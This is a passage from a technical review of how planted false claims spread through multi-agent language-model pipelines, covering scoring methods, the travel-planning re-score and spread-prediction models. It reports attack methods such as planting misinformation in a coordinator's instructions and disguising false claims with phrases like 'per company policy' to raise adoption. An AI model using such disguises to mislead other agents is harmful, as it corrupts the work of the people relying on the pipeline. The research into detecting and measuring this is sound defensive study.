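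The agents' written reasoning did not reliably show what they had adopted. Two human annotators read 60 reasoning traces from cases where an agent had followed the wrong draft, and they agreed almost perfectly that the agent had cited relevant evidence before giving the wrong answer. This is the reverse of the Lisbon case, where the agent mentions the wrong value and uses the right one. A scorer that looked for signs of the correct evidence would wrongly conclude that these agents had not adopted the error.

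Removing a whole message also removes more than the false claim. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts for one set of questions, a draft with a wrong conclusion still helped the downstream agent on 22 questions. In 86% of those, the correct answer appeared in the draft's reasoning. A cleaner test changes only the claim. Gong and colleagues edited only the final answer and the sentence stating the conclusion, and the effect was statistically significant in four of the nine model-task combinations they tested. The narrower edit had a less reliable effect, so it needs more runs to detect.

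An agent may also get the false claim from somewhere else. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had models write short articles from accurate and inaccurate sources, including earlier articles by models. One false claim placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington. Liu edited an earlier article so that "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location", but a later model still named Houston because its other sources did. In one of two samples covering twelve facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 36 of 48 new articles, both with and without the edits. The edits changed fewer than half of the earlier articles, which would also have weakened any effect. An unchanged conclusion is therefore evidence against reliance on the claim only if the experimenter has removed it from everything the agent reads.

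That includes anything an earlier agent derived from the claim. In the Boeing example, deleting the false $71.2 billion from the Analyst's text would leave the 8.3% rise that the Analyst computed from it. A Writer could still report that costs rose, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it hadn't relied on the error. The experimenter could instead give the Writer the Analyst's text from a clean run, but that text will probably differ in other ways.

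The test takes many agent calls because outputs vary by chance, so each one has to be rerun several times. The five-agent chain in the earlier worked example made 500 agent calls over 100 runs and produced 400 downstream outputs. Rerunning each output three times with the claim and three times without it would add 2,400 calls. It makes more sense to rerun only the outputs whose text leaves it unclear whether the agent adopted the error.

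Adoption is easier to detect if the agent states an answer before it sees the error. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied debates among three agents, one of which had read a false passage. They counted an agent as persuaded only if it disagreed with another agent on one turn and gave the other agent's answer on the next. An agent that already held the wrong answer therefore didn't count.

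They also measured how often agents switched to the answer of a dissenting agent that had not read the false passage. This happened 0.03 to 0.15 times per debate, compared with 0.17 to 0.53 times for the misinformed agent's answer. But the misinformed agent also disagreed with the others far more often. When it did disagree, agents were no more likely to switch to its answer than to an uninformed dissenter's, partly because the uninformed dissenter was usually right.

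An agent in a pipeline seldom has an earlier answer to compare with its later one, but the experimenter can ask for one before the agent reads the draft. Asking first probably wouldn't hide much adoption, because Gong and colleagues found that agents that answered before reading the draft were still drawn to its wrong conclusion.

### The travel-planning case

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how much counting mentions can distort a result. In the study, three agents planned a trip of five or seven days. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent handled flights and hotels, and an advisor covered weather and restaurants. The scoring used six facts: the destination, arrival airport, dates, budget, weather and trip length.

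Rodrigues injected three errors. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination and airport and required the agent to report them in every update. The advisor's instructions contained the weather for the wrong month. The planner's data covered only part of the trip, although the planner's instructions included the correct length.

In one condition, the agents exchanged no messages. In the broadcast condition, each agent sent its output to the other two, and pairs of agents also exchanged summaries to reconcile their views. GPT-4o-mini judged each output separately against the six facts, listing every fact that was incompatible with at least one statement in the output. The score was the share of facts flagged, averaged over eight outputs per trial. With agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with broadcasting.

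Rodrigues first interpreted this as contamination, meaning that broadcasting had carried one agent's error into the others' work. A June 2026 preprint had made the same claim from earlier runs, in which the rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658. But when Rodrigues read the later outputs, most of them seemed to report the wrong destination as the booking agent's claim.

Three new judges, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, then labelled 1,832 saved outputs. For each fact, they chose one of four labels:

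- **Asserted wrong:** the output states a wrong value as its own or plans on it.
- **Attributed:** a wrong value appears only as what another source says, or as one side of an open conflict.
- **Asserted correct:** every value the output gives is compatible with the fact.
- **Absent:** the output doesn't address the fact.

Each case received its majority label. Broadcasting changed the rate of wrong values that the agents asserted by -0.0208 (95% confidence interval -0.0458 to +0.0041), which is no detectable increase. When Rodrigues also counted attributed values, as the original judge had in effect done, the same labels gave an increase of 0.1996. Most of the original effect therefore came from what the judge had to count, rather than from a weak judge.

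The planner and advisor produced 50 of the scored outputs under broadcasting. By majority vote, the judges found that in 49 of them the agent attributed the wrong destination to another source without asserting it, and in the other the agent gave the correct destination.

Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim. Nobody can re-score the preprint's own runs because only the judge's summaries were saved, not the agents' outputs. Once the outputs existed, labelling them cost only $2.71 for 5,757 calls.

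The original judge miscounted even when the agents exchanged no messages. It flagged the trip length in all of the planner's outputs, but the planner asserted a wrong length in only 5% of them. In 92%, the planner pointed out that its data didn't cover the whole trip.

### Why the bias grows with exposure

Let *H*<sub>A</sub> be the rate of asserted wrong values, *H*<sub>T</sub> the rate of attributed ones and *H*<sub>M</sub> the rate of mentions. Each fact in each output gets exactly one label, so a mention is either an assertion or an attribution:

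*H*<sub>M</sub> = *H*<sub>A</sub> + *H*<sub>T</sub>

This holds in both conditions. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

Δ*H*<sub>M</sub> = Δ*H*<sub>A</sub> + Δ*H*<sub>T</sub>.

For the travel plans, the numbers are 0.1996 = -0.0208 + 0.2204. The change in mentions equals the change in assertions only if agents attribute wrong values equally often in both conditions.

That is unlikely when the conditions differ in how much the agents see of each other's work, because an agent can't report a teammate's error that it has never seen. Rodrigues writes the bias as a product of exposure and reporting. Suppose that no teammate mentions the wrong value in the condition without messages. For one affected fact, the other agents then add

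Δ*H*<sub>T</sub> = (1/*m*) Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *e*<sub>i</sub> *β*<sub>i</sub>,

where *m* is the number of facts scored, *w*<sub>i</sub> is agent *i*'s share of the scored outputs, *e*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that it sees the wrong value, and *β*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that it then only attributes it. If agents report what they see at a steady rate, the bias rises in proportion to exposure. Running more trials doesn't help, because the bias pushes every trial in the same direction.

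The planner and advisor wrote five of the eight scored outputs in each trial, and the wrong destination affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If all five outputs quoted both wrong values, the mention rate would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. The measured increase from their attributions was 0.204. On these labels, broadcasting produced nearly the largest possible increase in mentions of those two facts but no adoptions. In two other protocols, where agents exchanged summaries instead of full outputs, the attributed rate rose by only 0.0194 and 0.0149.

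A mention count can also miss an improvement. The booking agent, whose instructions contained the wrong destination, asserted it in 96% of its outputs when agents exchanged no messages and in 80% when they broadcast messages. In the other 20%, it reported that its teammates disagreed, but the number of mentions stayed the same. Choosing a communication protocol by this count would tend to favour agents that ignore or conceal disagreements.

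### How far the re-score can be trusted

The original comparison had only ten broadcast trials, which covered six of the eight travel scenarios. No human has checked the judges' labels yet, although Rodrigues set aside 120 outputs for a human annotator before the judges began. The three judges agreed well with each other (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.763), but they could all be making the same mistakes.

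Rodrigues checked that the asserted score could detect errors at all. The score was 0.12 higher in trials with injected errors than in clean ones, but 97% of that difference came from the booking agent, whose instructions were to state the wrong values. So the check doesn't show that the judges would notice a teammate adopting the error less openly.

The prompts also told the agents to flag discrepancies, which may have made them unusually likely to attribute an error instead of adopting it. In November 2026, Rodrigues ran 40 new trials per condition, with and without these instructions. Mentions still rose under broadcasting without them, so the instructions alone don't explain the increase.

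The new trials gave a less clear answer about assertions. With the original prompts, the rate of wrong assertions fell by 0.0505 under broadcasting when both Claude judges had to identify an assertion for it to count, but rose by 0.0161 (interval 0.0024 to 0.0299) when one judge was enough. The judges came from the same company as the agents' model, which could have affected their labels. In the earlier runs with agents based on Llama 3.3, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination.

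The contrast was larger with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. In 16 trials per condition, one Claude judge found that the rate at which agents asserted the error fell from 0.156 to 0.018 under broadcasting, while the rate of mentions rose from 0.345 to 0.573. Together, these runs give much stronger evidence that counting mentions exaggerates spread than that agents never adopt the error.

### An attributed error can still reach other agents

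An agent that attributes an error to a source hasn't adopted it, but the next agent can still read it. In another part of Liu's experiment, writers received either articles from the previous round or new outside material of the same length. When they received the earlier articles, more of the 96 final articles contained the complete false claim (92, compared with 85 for outside material), but fewer endorsed it (14, compared with 22).

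These differences are small, and one of the four models, Kimi K2.6, accounted for six of the seven extra appearances. A second model judge gave lower counts, but they changed in the same directions, with articles containing the claim rising from 79 to 84 and endorsements falling from 19 to 9.

Liu separates errors that an article rejects from errors that it leaves open. In the Houston example, a writer that says "most community posts place the event in Houston" has not endorsed the claim, but it gives a later writer the city's name and a reason to repeat it. A writer that calls Houston a mistake also passes on the name, but with a correction. Rodrigues's "attributed" label includes both kinds of statement. In a pipeline, they need separate labels because only the correction clearly counts as detection.

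### What each scoring method gets wrong

| Method | What it wrongly counts as adoption | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | Quotations and rejections | Paraphrases and conclusions that omit the false value |
| Numeric matcher | Quoted figures and unrelated figures of similar size | Changed units and conclusions without numbers |
| Judge that flags any contradiction | Reports of another agent's claim | Reliance that leaves no false statement in the text |
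| Judge that separates assertion from attribution | Some borderline summaries | Reliance that isn't visible in the text |
| Human reader | Some borderline summaries | Reliance that isn't visible in the text, and details lost through fatigue |
| Rerun without the claim | Changes due to chance or to other missing information | Reliance on a claim that also arrives by another route |

Exact matching takes little compute and is repeatable, which suits a codeword, but Xie and colleagues' matcher treated an agent as clean if it changed a letter's case or added a space inside the codeword. The numeric matcher that Singh and Pawar used on financial reports allows a 1% difference, so it still matches lightly rounded figures, but it doesn't identify whose figure it has found. Matching works better on a final answer than on a whole discussion. Becker and colleagues' program first extracts each agent's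 answer and marks unclear cases as ambiguous, which should exclude most wrong answers that an agent only discusses.

A model can judge entailment, but the choice of model matters. Xie and colleagues tested how well several methods could tell whether established facts supported a claim, using human-labelled claims taken mostly from real agent logs. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported support for 20.5% of the claims that had none. In a propagation experiment, such mistakes would add adoptions that never happened to the count. A small model trained for this kind of comparison made the mistake on only 2.3% of unsupported claims, although its overall accuracy was lower, at 71.2% against 78.8%. A larger model of the same type made no such mistakes and reached 82.7% accuracy. Simple word overlap reached 11.5%. The percentages would fit a test set of as few as 52 claims, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

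Model judges can also fail because their replies are cut off. In some of Rodrigues's later runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning before its labels and reached the length limit. With one wording of the prompt, 442 of 648 replies had at least one unreadable label. The scoring rule counted unreadable labels as "not flagged", so broadcasting appeared to reduce mentions. With the original wording, which led to 37 such replies, the same judge's labels showed an increase.

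Human readers also need clear rules. Before the re-score, Rodrigues sorted the 50 teammate outputs with help from a language model, confirmed the results personally, and classed six as going beyond a report. One contained the line "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)", which could be a report or the agent's own working plan. The three judges later labelled all six as attributed. Counting them as assertions would change the broadcast effect to +0.0042, still indistinguishable from zero. Labelling such outputs differently could change the result of a smaller experiment or one with more unclear outputs.

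### A labelling procedure

The labeling scheme below extends Rodrigues's with Liu's distinction between rejected and open claims and a separate label for reliance. The examples assume that the correct destination is Barcelona.

| Label | Example | Adoption? | Detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted wrong | "Day 1: arrive in Lisbon." | Yes | No |
| Relied on | A list of Lisbon's museums that never names the city | Yes | No |
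| Attributed, left open | "The booking agent has Lisbon." | No | No |
| Attributed, rejected | "The booking agent has Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona." | No | Yes |
| Asserted correct | "Day 1: arrive in Barcelona." | No | No |
| Absent | "Pack comfortable shoes." | No | No |

1. Before the runs, write down the false claim, the correct value and every fact that depends on it. A wrong destination also makes the airport wrong, for example. Decide whether an agent that reports a conflict without choosing a side has detected the error.

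2. Save every agent's full output and everything it read. Use text or number matching to find likely mentions, but also read a sample of outputs with no match, since an agent can rely on an error without naming it.

3. Give a model judge the facts and one output at a time, without revealing the condition. Ask for one label per fact and a short quotation to support any label that involves a wrong value. If an output asserts the wrong value anywhere, label it as asserted wrong even if the correct value appears elsewhere.

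4. Use at least two judges, preferably from companies that didn't make the agents' models. Report each judge's result as well as the combined one. Treat unreadable labels as missing, and repeat those calls where possible.

5. If an output's conclusion might depend on the error, rerun that agent several times with the claim and several times without it. Remove the claim and anything derived from it from all of the agent's inputs. Label the output as relied on only if the conclusion changes consistently.

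6. Test the judges on outputs whose labels are already known. Include some in which a downstream agent has quietly used the false value, because judges may recognise open assertions and still miss these.

7. Have people label a random sample from each condition without seeing the judges' labels. If they disagree often about adoption, revise the definitions and label the outputs again before comparing conditions.

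8. Calculate reach from outputs labelled as asserted wrong or relied on, and agents' detections from those labelled as rejected. Report the attributed, left-open rate separately, because agents further down the pipeline may still adopt those errors.

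## How far does an error travel, and can that be predicted?

Chen and colleagues measured how far one error travels as a chain gets longer. They put one fault into stage 1 of arithmetic chains with 3 to 7 stages, in which a Claude agent used the number from each stage in the next. The mean number of corrupted later stages, which they call the cascade radius, rose from 0.93 in the shortest chain to 4.67 in the longest.

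They tested five faults, with 30 runs of each at every length. In one, a tool failed. In another, an ambiguous instruction left the agent to guess which operation to perform. They class the other three as latent: misleading material in the agent's context, conflicting results from other agents, and an action taken too early. The averages above exclude only the tool failure.

| Stages | Each latent fault | Ambiguous instruction | Mean of these four faults | Tool failure |
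|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.63 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.7 | 4.67 | 0 |

The tool failure never spread, because the agent did the calculation by hand. The latent faults always corrupted as many stages as the measure allows, which is the total number of stages minus 2. Chen and colleagues don't explain why it is minus 2 rather than minus 1, but it would make sense if they number the stages from zero, so that "stage 1" is the second stage.

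### How much of this result is built into the task

Suppose an early stage should produce 10 but produces 12, and the next stage multiplies by 3. An agent that multiplies correctly gets 36 instead of 30. To get 30, it would need to make a second mistake that exactly cancelled the first, or find the correct input somewhere else. A competent agent therefore passes the error on, and the cascade radius grows with the length of the chain because a longer chain has more stages to corrupt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is partly built in for this reason.

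Only the ambiguous instruction, of the four faults, had a result that could vary much. Its cascade radius was between 63% and 74% of the maximum at every length. That is roughly what we would expect if the agent guessed the right operation about 30% of the time, stopping the error at once, and otherwise carried the error to the end.

A separate experiment on a four-stage chain had the same pattern. The agent solved 30% of the tasks with an ambiguous instruction, and the mean cascade radius was 1.40, which is 70% of the maximum of 2. For every fault in that experiment, the cascade radius equals the failure rate multiplied by 2, so it provides no information beyond the success rate. In a pipeline where some errors stop halfway, the success rate alone would not determine the cascade radius.

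Chen and colleagues presented the same four-stage calculation as a loan application to check that they were measuring the model's behaviour and not just the structure of the task. The stages became an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. Success after a tool failure fell from 100% to 70%, and success after an ambiguous instruction rose from 30% to 40%, so the wording seems to affect how the agent handles these two faults. The latent faults still caused every run to fail, but this is weak evidence about a real loan office, because the calculation was the same and a real risk analyst could look at the applicant's documents.

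They also ran the arithmetic version with three Claude models. All three recovered from every tool failure but never from misleading context or premature action. Opus 4.8, the strongest of the three, solved 10% of the tasks with an ambiguous instruction, compared with 33% for Sonnet 4.6 and 20% for Haiku 4.5. With 30 runs per model, that difference could be due to chance. Opus also recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs, while the other two never did. So a stronger model helped very little, as expected if the later stages lacked the information needed to correct the error.

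Another test supports this explanation. When the experimenters gave the model the correct value from before the fault and allowed it to make corrections, it recovered from 67% of the latent faults. Without that value, it recovered from 8%, about the same as with no special handling. It then had nothing to compare the error with, just as the Reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had no company filing to check.

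### What a longer chain does to reach

Suppose every agent that receives an error adopts it with the same probability *q*, and that an agent can get it only from the agent just before. In a chain of *n* agents with the error planted in the first, the mean reach is

*q* + *q*² + … + *q*<sup>n−1</sup>.

If *q* is 1, mean reach is *n* − 1, so it grows by one with each added agent. Chen and colleagues found nearly this pattern. If *q* is 0.8, mean reach is about 3.5 in a chain of ten agents and stays below 4 however long the chain gets, because few errors make it to the far end.

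Running the same pipeline at several lengths can therefore help show whether the added agents stop errors. If reach keeps rising by about the same amount with each added agent, those agents are stopping almost none. If it levels off, each agent probably stops a share of them. In practice *q* will vary from agent to agent, and it may rise along the chain, as it did in the earlier worked example. A reach curve that levels off and then climbs again would be a sign of such a rise.

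### A model of spread

Xie and colleagues have a more general model, which also covers teams whose agents talk back and forth. They model the spread of an error much as epidemiologists model the spread of an infection. Each agent *i* has a probability *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) of having adopted the error at round *t*, and coverage is the average of these probabilities over all agents. Unlike reach, coverage includes the agent where the error entered. If that agent keeps the error, a coverage of 0.92 among five agents means that, on average, 3.6 of the other four have adopted it.

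The model has two parameters. The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent with the error passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in one round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

The update for agent *i* follows in four steps:

1. Agent *j* has the error with probability *s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*), so it passes the error to agent *i* with probability β*s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) and fails to do so with probability 1 − β*s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*).

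2. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of these failure probabilities, ∏(1 − β*s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*)), taken over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads.

3. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − ∏(1 − β*s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*)). If β is 0.5 and agent *i* reads two agents that both have the error, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

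4. Only an agent without the error can newly adopt it, so this probability is multiplied by 1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*). An agent that already has the error keeps it with probability 1 − δ.

Together these give

*s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)) [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*))].

The independence assumption in the second step is doubtful for language models. An agent that rejects a claim from one agent will probably reject the same claim from another, so four agents passing on the same error may not amount to four independent chances of adoption.

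To find out whether a small error will grow, Xie and colleagues simplify the formula for the early rounds, when every *s*<sub>i</sub> is close to zero. Products of small probabilities are then negligible, and the term in square brackets is approximately β times the sum of the *s*<sub>j</sub>. If **s** is the list of all the probabilities, the update becomes

**s**(*t*+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*).

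Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and *A* is a table of who reads whom, with a 1 wherever agent *i* reads agent *j* and a 0 elsewhere. The spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It describes how strongly the links reinforce an error that circulates for many rounds. In the long run, each round multiplies the error by about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*). This is greater than 1, and the error grows, when

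βρ(*A*) > δ.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to experiments with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials per layout. They tracked the planted codeword, so these values describe copying rather than belief. The spectral radii in the table follow from the paper's definitions of the layouts.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) − δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: a hub exchanges messages with four others | 0.670 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 1.000 |
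| One-way chain | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.920 |
| Chain with some return links | 0.850 | 0.020 | Depends on the links | Depends on the links | 0.823 |
| Mesh: every agent reads every other | 0.370 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.46 | 0.982 |

### The growth condition fails on a pipeline

The condition predicts no growth for the one-way chain, yet the codeword reached a coverage of 0.92. Hidden return links can't explain this, because Xie and colleagues define the chain as exactly four links, each running from one agent to the next. Any network without loops has a spectral radius of zero, so the condition would wrongly predict no growth for every one-way pipeline, whatever the value of β.

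The condition predicts decline in a case where the simplified formula gives growth. Suppose the first agent has a small probability *x* of holding the error and the others have none. With the fitted values, after one round the first agent has a probability of 0.995*x* and the second has 0.92*x*, so the total has nearly doubled to 1.915*x*.

The spectral radius describes what happens after many rounds. In a chain, the error can't circulate, so it slowly decays once it has passed every agent. With a recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent's probability of holding the error would take about 138 rounds to fall by half. The experiment lasted five rounds, and a pipeline that runs each agent once finishes long before the decay matters.

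The condition can also predict growth when an error barely spreads. Xie and colleagues refitted the model after adding a defence that screens messages. In a star built with the software framework LangGraph, the strictest version of the defence reduced β to 0.04. The value of βρ(*A*) − δ was still positive, at 0.07, so the error should have grown, but final coverage was only 0.04. Growth of 7% per round adds little in a short run. Someone who runs a pipeline needs to know how far an error will get in a fixed number of steps, and the sign of βρ(*A*) − δ isn't enough to predict that. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

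### What the fitted values can predict

The full update formula doesn't have this flaw, because it can produce growth in a one-way chain. Its fitted curve closely followed the observed one, with a mean squared error of 0.0008. But Xie and colleagues chose β and δ to match the observed curves, so the close fit doesn't show that the model can predict how an error will spread in a new pipeline.

The fitted β also changes with the layout, from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the mesh. If β described only how readily agents copy, it should be about the same in both. The difference may come from the independence assumption. With a β of 0.92, the formula would treat messages from four infected colleagues as four nearly certain infections, so a lower β may have been necessary to fit the mesh results. Whatever the reason, measuring β in a chain would not have predicted the spread in a mesh.

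The fit's starting point is another problem for pipelines. Xie and colleagues started every agent at the average coverage observed in the first round, instead of starting with one infected agent. In the chain model, the first agent reads no other agent, so its probability of infection can never rise above this starting value. If only the planted agent had repeated the codeword in the first round, the starting value would have been 0.2, and average coverage could never have exceeded (0.2 + 4)/5, or 0.84, even with the other four agents at 1. The fitted curve ends near 0.92, so it must have started higher, after the codeword had reached other agents. The fitted β of 0.92 therefore doesn't measure the first handoff, which is often the one a pipeline's owner most wants to know about.

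The model fitted less well when Xie and colleagues applied it to records of attacks that used false claims instead of codewords. The mean squared error was 0.029, or a typical error of about 17 percentage points. In that test, CrewAI and LangGraph both had a star layout, but the false claim reached the final product in 42.2% of runs with CrewAI and 99.7% with LangGraph, a difference that the layout alone would not have predicted.

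### Entry point and wording

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the first or coordinating agent. They tested six frameworks, with teams of three or four agents, and this time they didn't count an agent that rejected the notice. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, which used a chain of four agents, an average of 89.2% had. Several teams included a reviewer, but the notice still spread.

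When the error started with an ordinary worker in a star, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, compared with 100% in both when it started with the coordinator. An ordinary worker's claims reach the others only through the coordinator, which may not pass them on.

The LangGraph figure may also be low because the error often never entered the conversation, which would make the result less reassuring. One infected agent in a team of four is already 25% coverage, so if 9.7% is the average, even the worker with the planted error didn't have it at the end of most runs. The coordinator in this system decides which worker to call, and it may never have called that worker in those runs.

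The wording of the error mattered at least as much as where it started. Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into messages, either plainly or disguised with a phrase such as "per company policy". On general-knowledge tasks in LangChain, the plain version reached the final product in 3.3% of runs and the disguised version in 95.0%. The disguise raised the rate to between 85% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was between 31.7% and 51.7%. The rate for the plain version was at most 12% in all but one combination of framework and task.

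Each comparison used the same agents and layout, so no single transmission probability could describe how a team responds to false claims in general. An experimenter who tests only blunt errors could conclude that a pipeline hardly spreads errors.

### Predicting spread from each agent's responses

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REPA, for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. REPA measures how each agent responds to altered input and then combines the measurements according to the workflow.

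The method starts with pairs of runs on the same task, one with the original text and one with an error added. A language-model judge compares what each agent read in the two runs, then what it wrote, and scores each difference from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

From these scores, Yu and colleagues fit two maps for each agent. The input map, *A*, estimates how much of a change in the source text or in earlier agents' messages appears in what the agent reads. This *A* is unrelated to the table of links in Xie and colleagues' model. The response map, *M*, estimates how much of a change in what the agent reads appears in what it writes:

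change in input = *A* × changes in the source and earlier outputs

change in output = *M* × change in input.

*A* and *M* are matrices because there are four scores. With a single score, they would be ordinary numbers. Using matrices means that a factual change in the input can lead to, for example, a less relevant output.

Fitting the maps separately helps explain why an agent resists an error. Two hypothetical agents might each pass on 45% of a change in the message they receive. The first has an *A* of 0.5 and an *M* of 0.9, so it repeats most of what it reads, but the false message is only part of its input. The second has an *A* of 0.9 and an *M* of 0.5, so it takes in most of the change but repeats only about half of it. If an engineer cut both agents' inputs down to the message alone, the first would probably become much more vulnerable.

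To predict the change in the final output, Yu and colleagues start from the measured change at the point where the error enters. They calculate the first agent's output, use this prediction as input to the next agent, and continue to the end. For a path through agents 0 to *k*, the contribution is

*M*<sub>k</sub>*A*<sub>k</sub> … *M*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>0</sub>*B*,

where *B* maps the planted change into the first agent's input. If the workflow has several paths, their contributions add up. This is close to the path weights that Hiller and colleagues calculated for aircraft-braking software, except that it multiplies sizes of change instead of probabilities.

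When agents exchange messages for several rounds, the method treats each call to an agent as a separate step, so the calculation always ends after a fixed number of steps. It needs no growth condition, so it works for both one-way pipelines and teams with feedback.

Adding up the paths can't account for redundancy. In Zhou and colleagues' flat layout, the final agent could often succeed if one of two copies of the evidence was clean, but failed if both were bad. If each bad copy has almost no effect alone, the sum predicts almost no effect from both together. The method may therefore underestimate the damage when an error reaches every source in a redundant system.

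### How well the predictions worked

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used six workflows: a sequential chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. Within each workflow, they varied the type of error and where it entered. They then ranked these conditions by the predicted change in the final output and compared that ranking with the measured one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

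The main alternative was to regress the final change directly on the planted change, leaving out the agents in between.

| Base model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Mean absolute error, REPA | Mean absolute error, direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

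REPA's average rank correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. But it predicted the size of the change only slightly better, and an average error above 0.2 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The method could help an engineer decide which of two conditions is worse, but not whether either is acceptable.

Yu and colleagues extended the test to ten subjects in a benchmark called ErrPropBench-10. Its 1,500 questions come from three existing sets that require multi-step reasoning and from seven subjects such as DNA, photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The error in predicted size varied much more. For DNA, the rank correlation was 0.93 and the average error was 0.02, while for photosynthesis they were 0.82 and 0.39. A good ranking in a new subject is therefore weak evidence that the predicted amounts are accurate.

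The predictions are about how much an error changes the final text, which can change even if no agent adopts the error. For example, an agent might add a paragraph rejecting the false claim. The accuracy of the final answers measures harm more directly.

Accuracy depended heavily on how many agents received the error. When the error was in the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the six workflows, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, the average loss was about 2 to 4 points. The loss also varied by workflow. With the 14B model and a shared error, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. The 122B model was the most accurate in every workflow when no error was injected, but a shared error still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points.

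Because the entry point has a large effect, some of REPA's better ranking may also come from using information about which agents received the error, rather than from measuring each agent's response. The direct regression fits one map for all the entry points in a workflow, so it doesn't use this information. A direct regression with a separate map for each entry point would be a fairer comparison.

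### The judge behind the predictions

Everything in REPA depends on the judge's scores, so Yu and colleagues audited the judge on 200 pairs of outputs. They compared its scores with the average of those GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same pairs, each using two differently worded prompts. They had no human labels for comparison.

The two reference models' scores agreed well on factual errors, with a concordance of 0.93 (1 means identical scores), and less well on hallucination, at 0.75. Their scores for faithfulness to sources were less consistent. The best candidate judges reached a concordance with the reference of 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the judge and put most weight on the factual error and hallucination scores.

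According to the paper, however, the audit doesn't validate the main predictions. Those came from an earlier scoring procedure, in which the judge was told about the intended error and instructed to ignore it. With this information, the judge may find the error more consistently at every step, which would make the error's spread look more predictable than it is. This would affect the direct regression too, but REPA relies on many more of the judge's scores. Repeating the predictions with a judge that isn't told about the error would show whether the information inflated predictability.

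The three base models also come from one developer, Alibaba, and every agent in a workflow used the same model. The results may not hold for pipelines that mix models from several companies or whose agents use tools.

Fitting the maps takes many measurements. Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 per agent, based on their tests of a simpler measure than the maps, the ratio of output change to input change. With 100 measurements, the range of their estimates was 19% to 24% as wide as with five. This is close to the 22% expected from averaging alone, so halving the range again would take about 400 measurements per agent.

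A related calculation can trace a failure back to the faulty agent. The experimenters disabled one agent, making it return only a placeholder, then looked for the agent whose decline couldn't be explained by the decline of earlier agents. This method found the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change. A placeholder is easier to recognise than a fluent false claim, so the success rate for injected errors could be much lower.

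### Amplification factors measure something else

Some papers report an "error amplification factor", which is a different quantity from reach. The best-known figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering tasks such as web browsing, financial analysis and software repair. Teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator.

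In an independent team, the agents work in isolation and the system combines their results at the end, so no agent can adopt another's error. The first figure therefore can't mean that an error spread to 17 agents. Kim and colleagues also did not plant an error and follow it. They call the factor "trace-level", meaning it concerns errors in the records of the runs.

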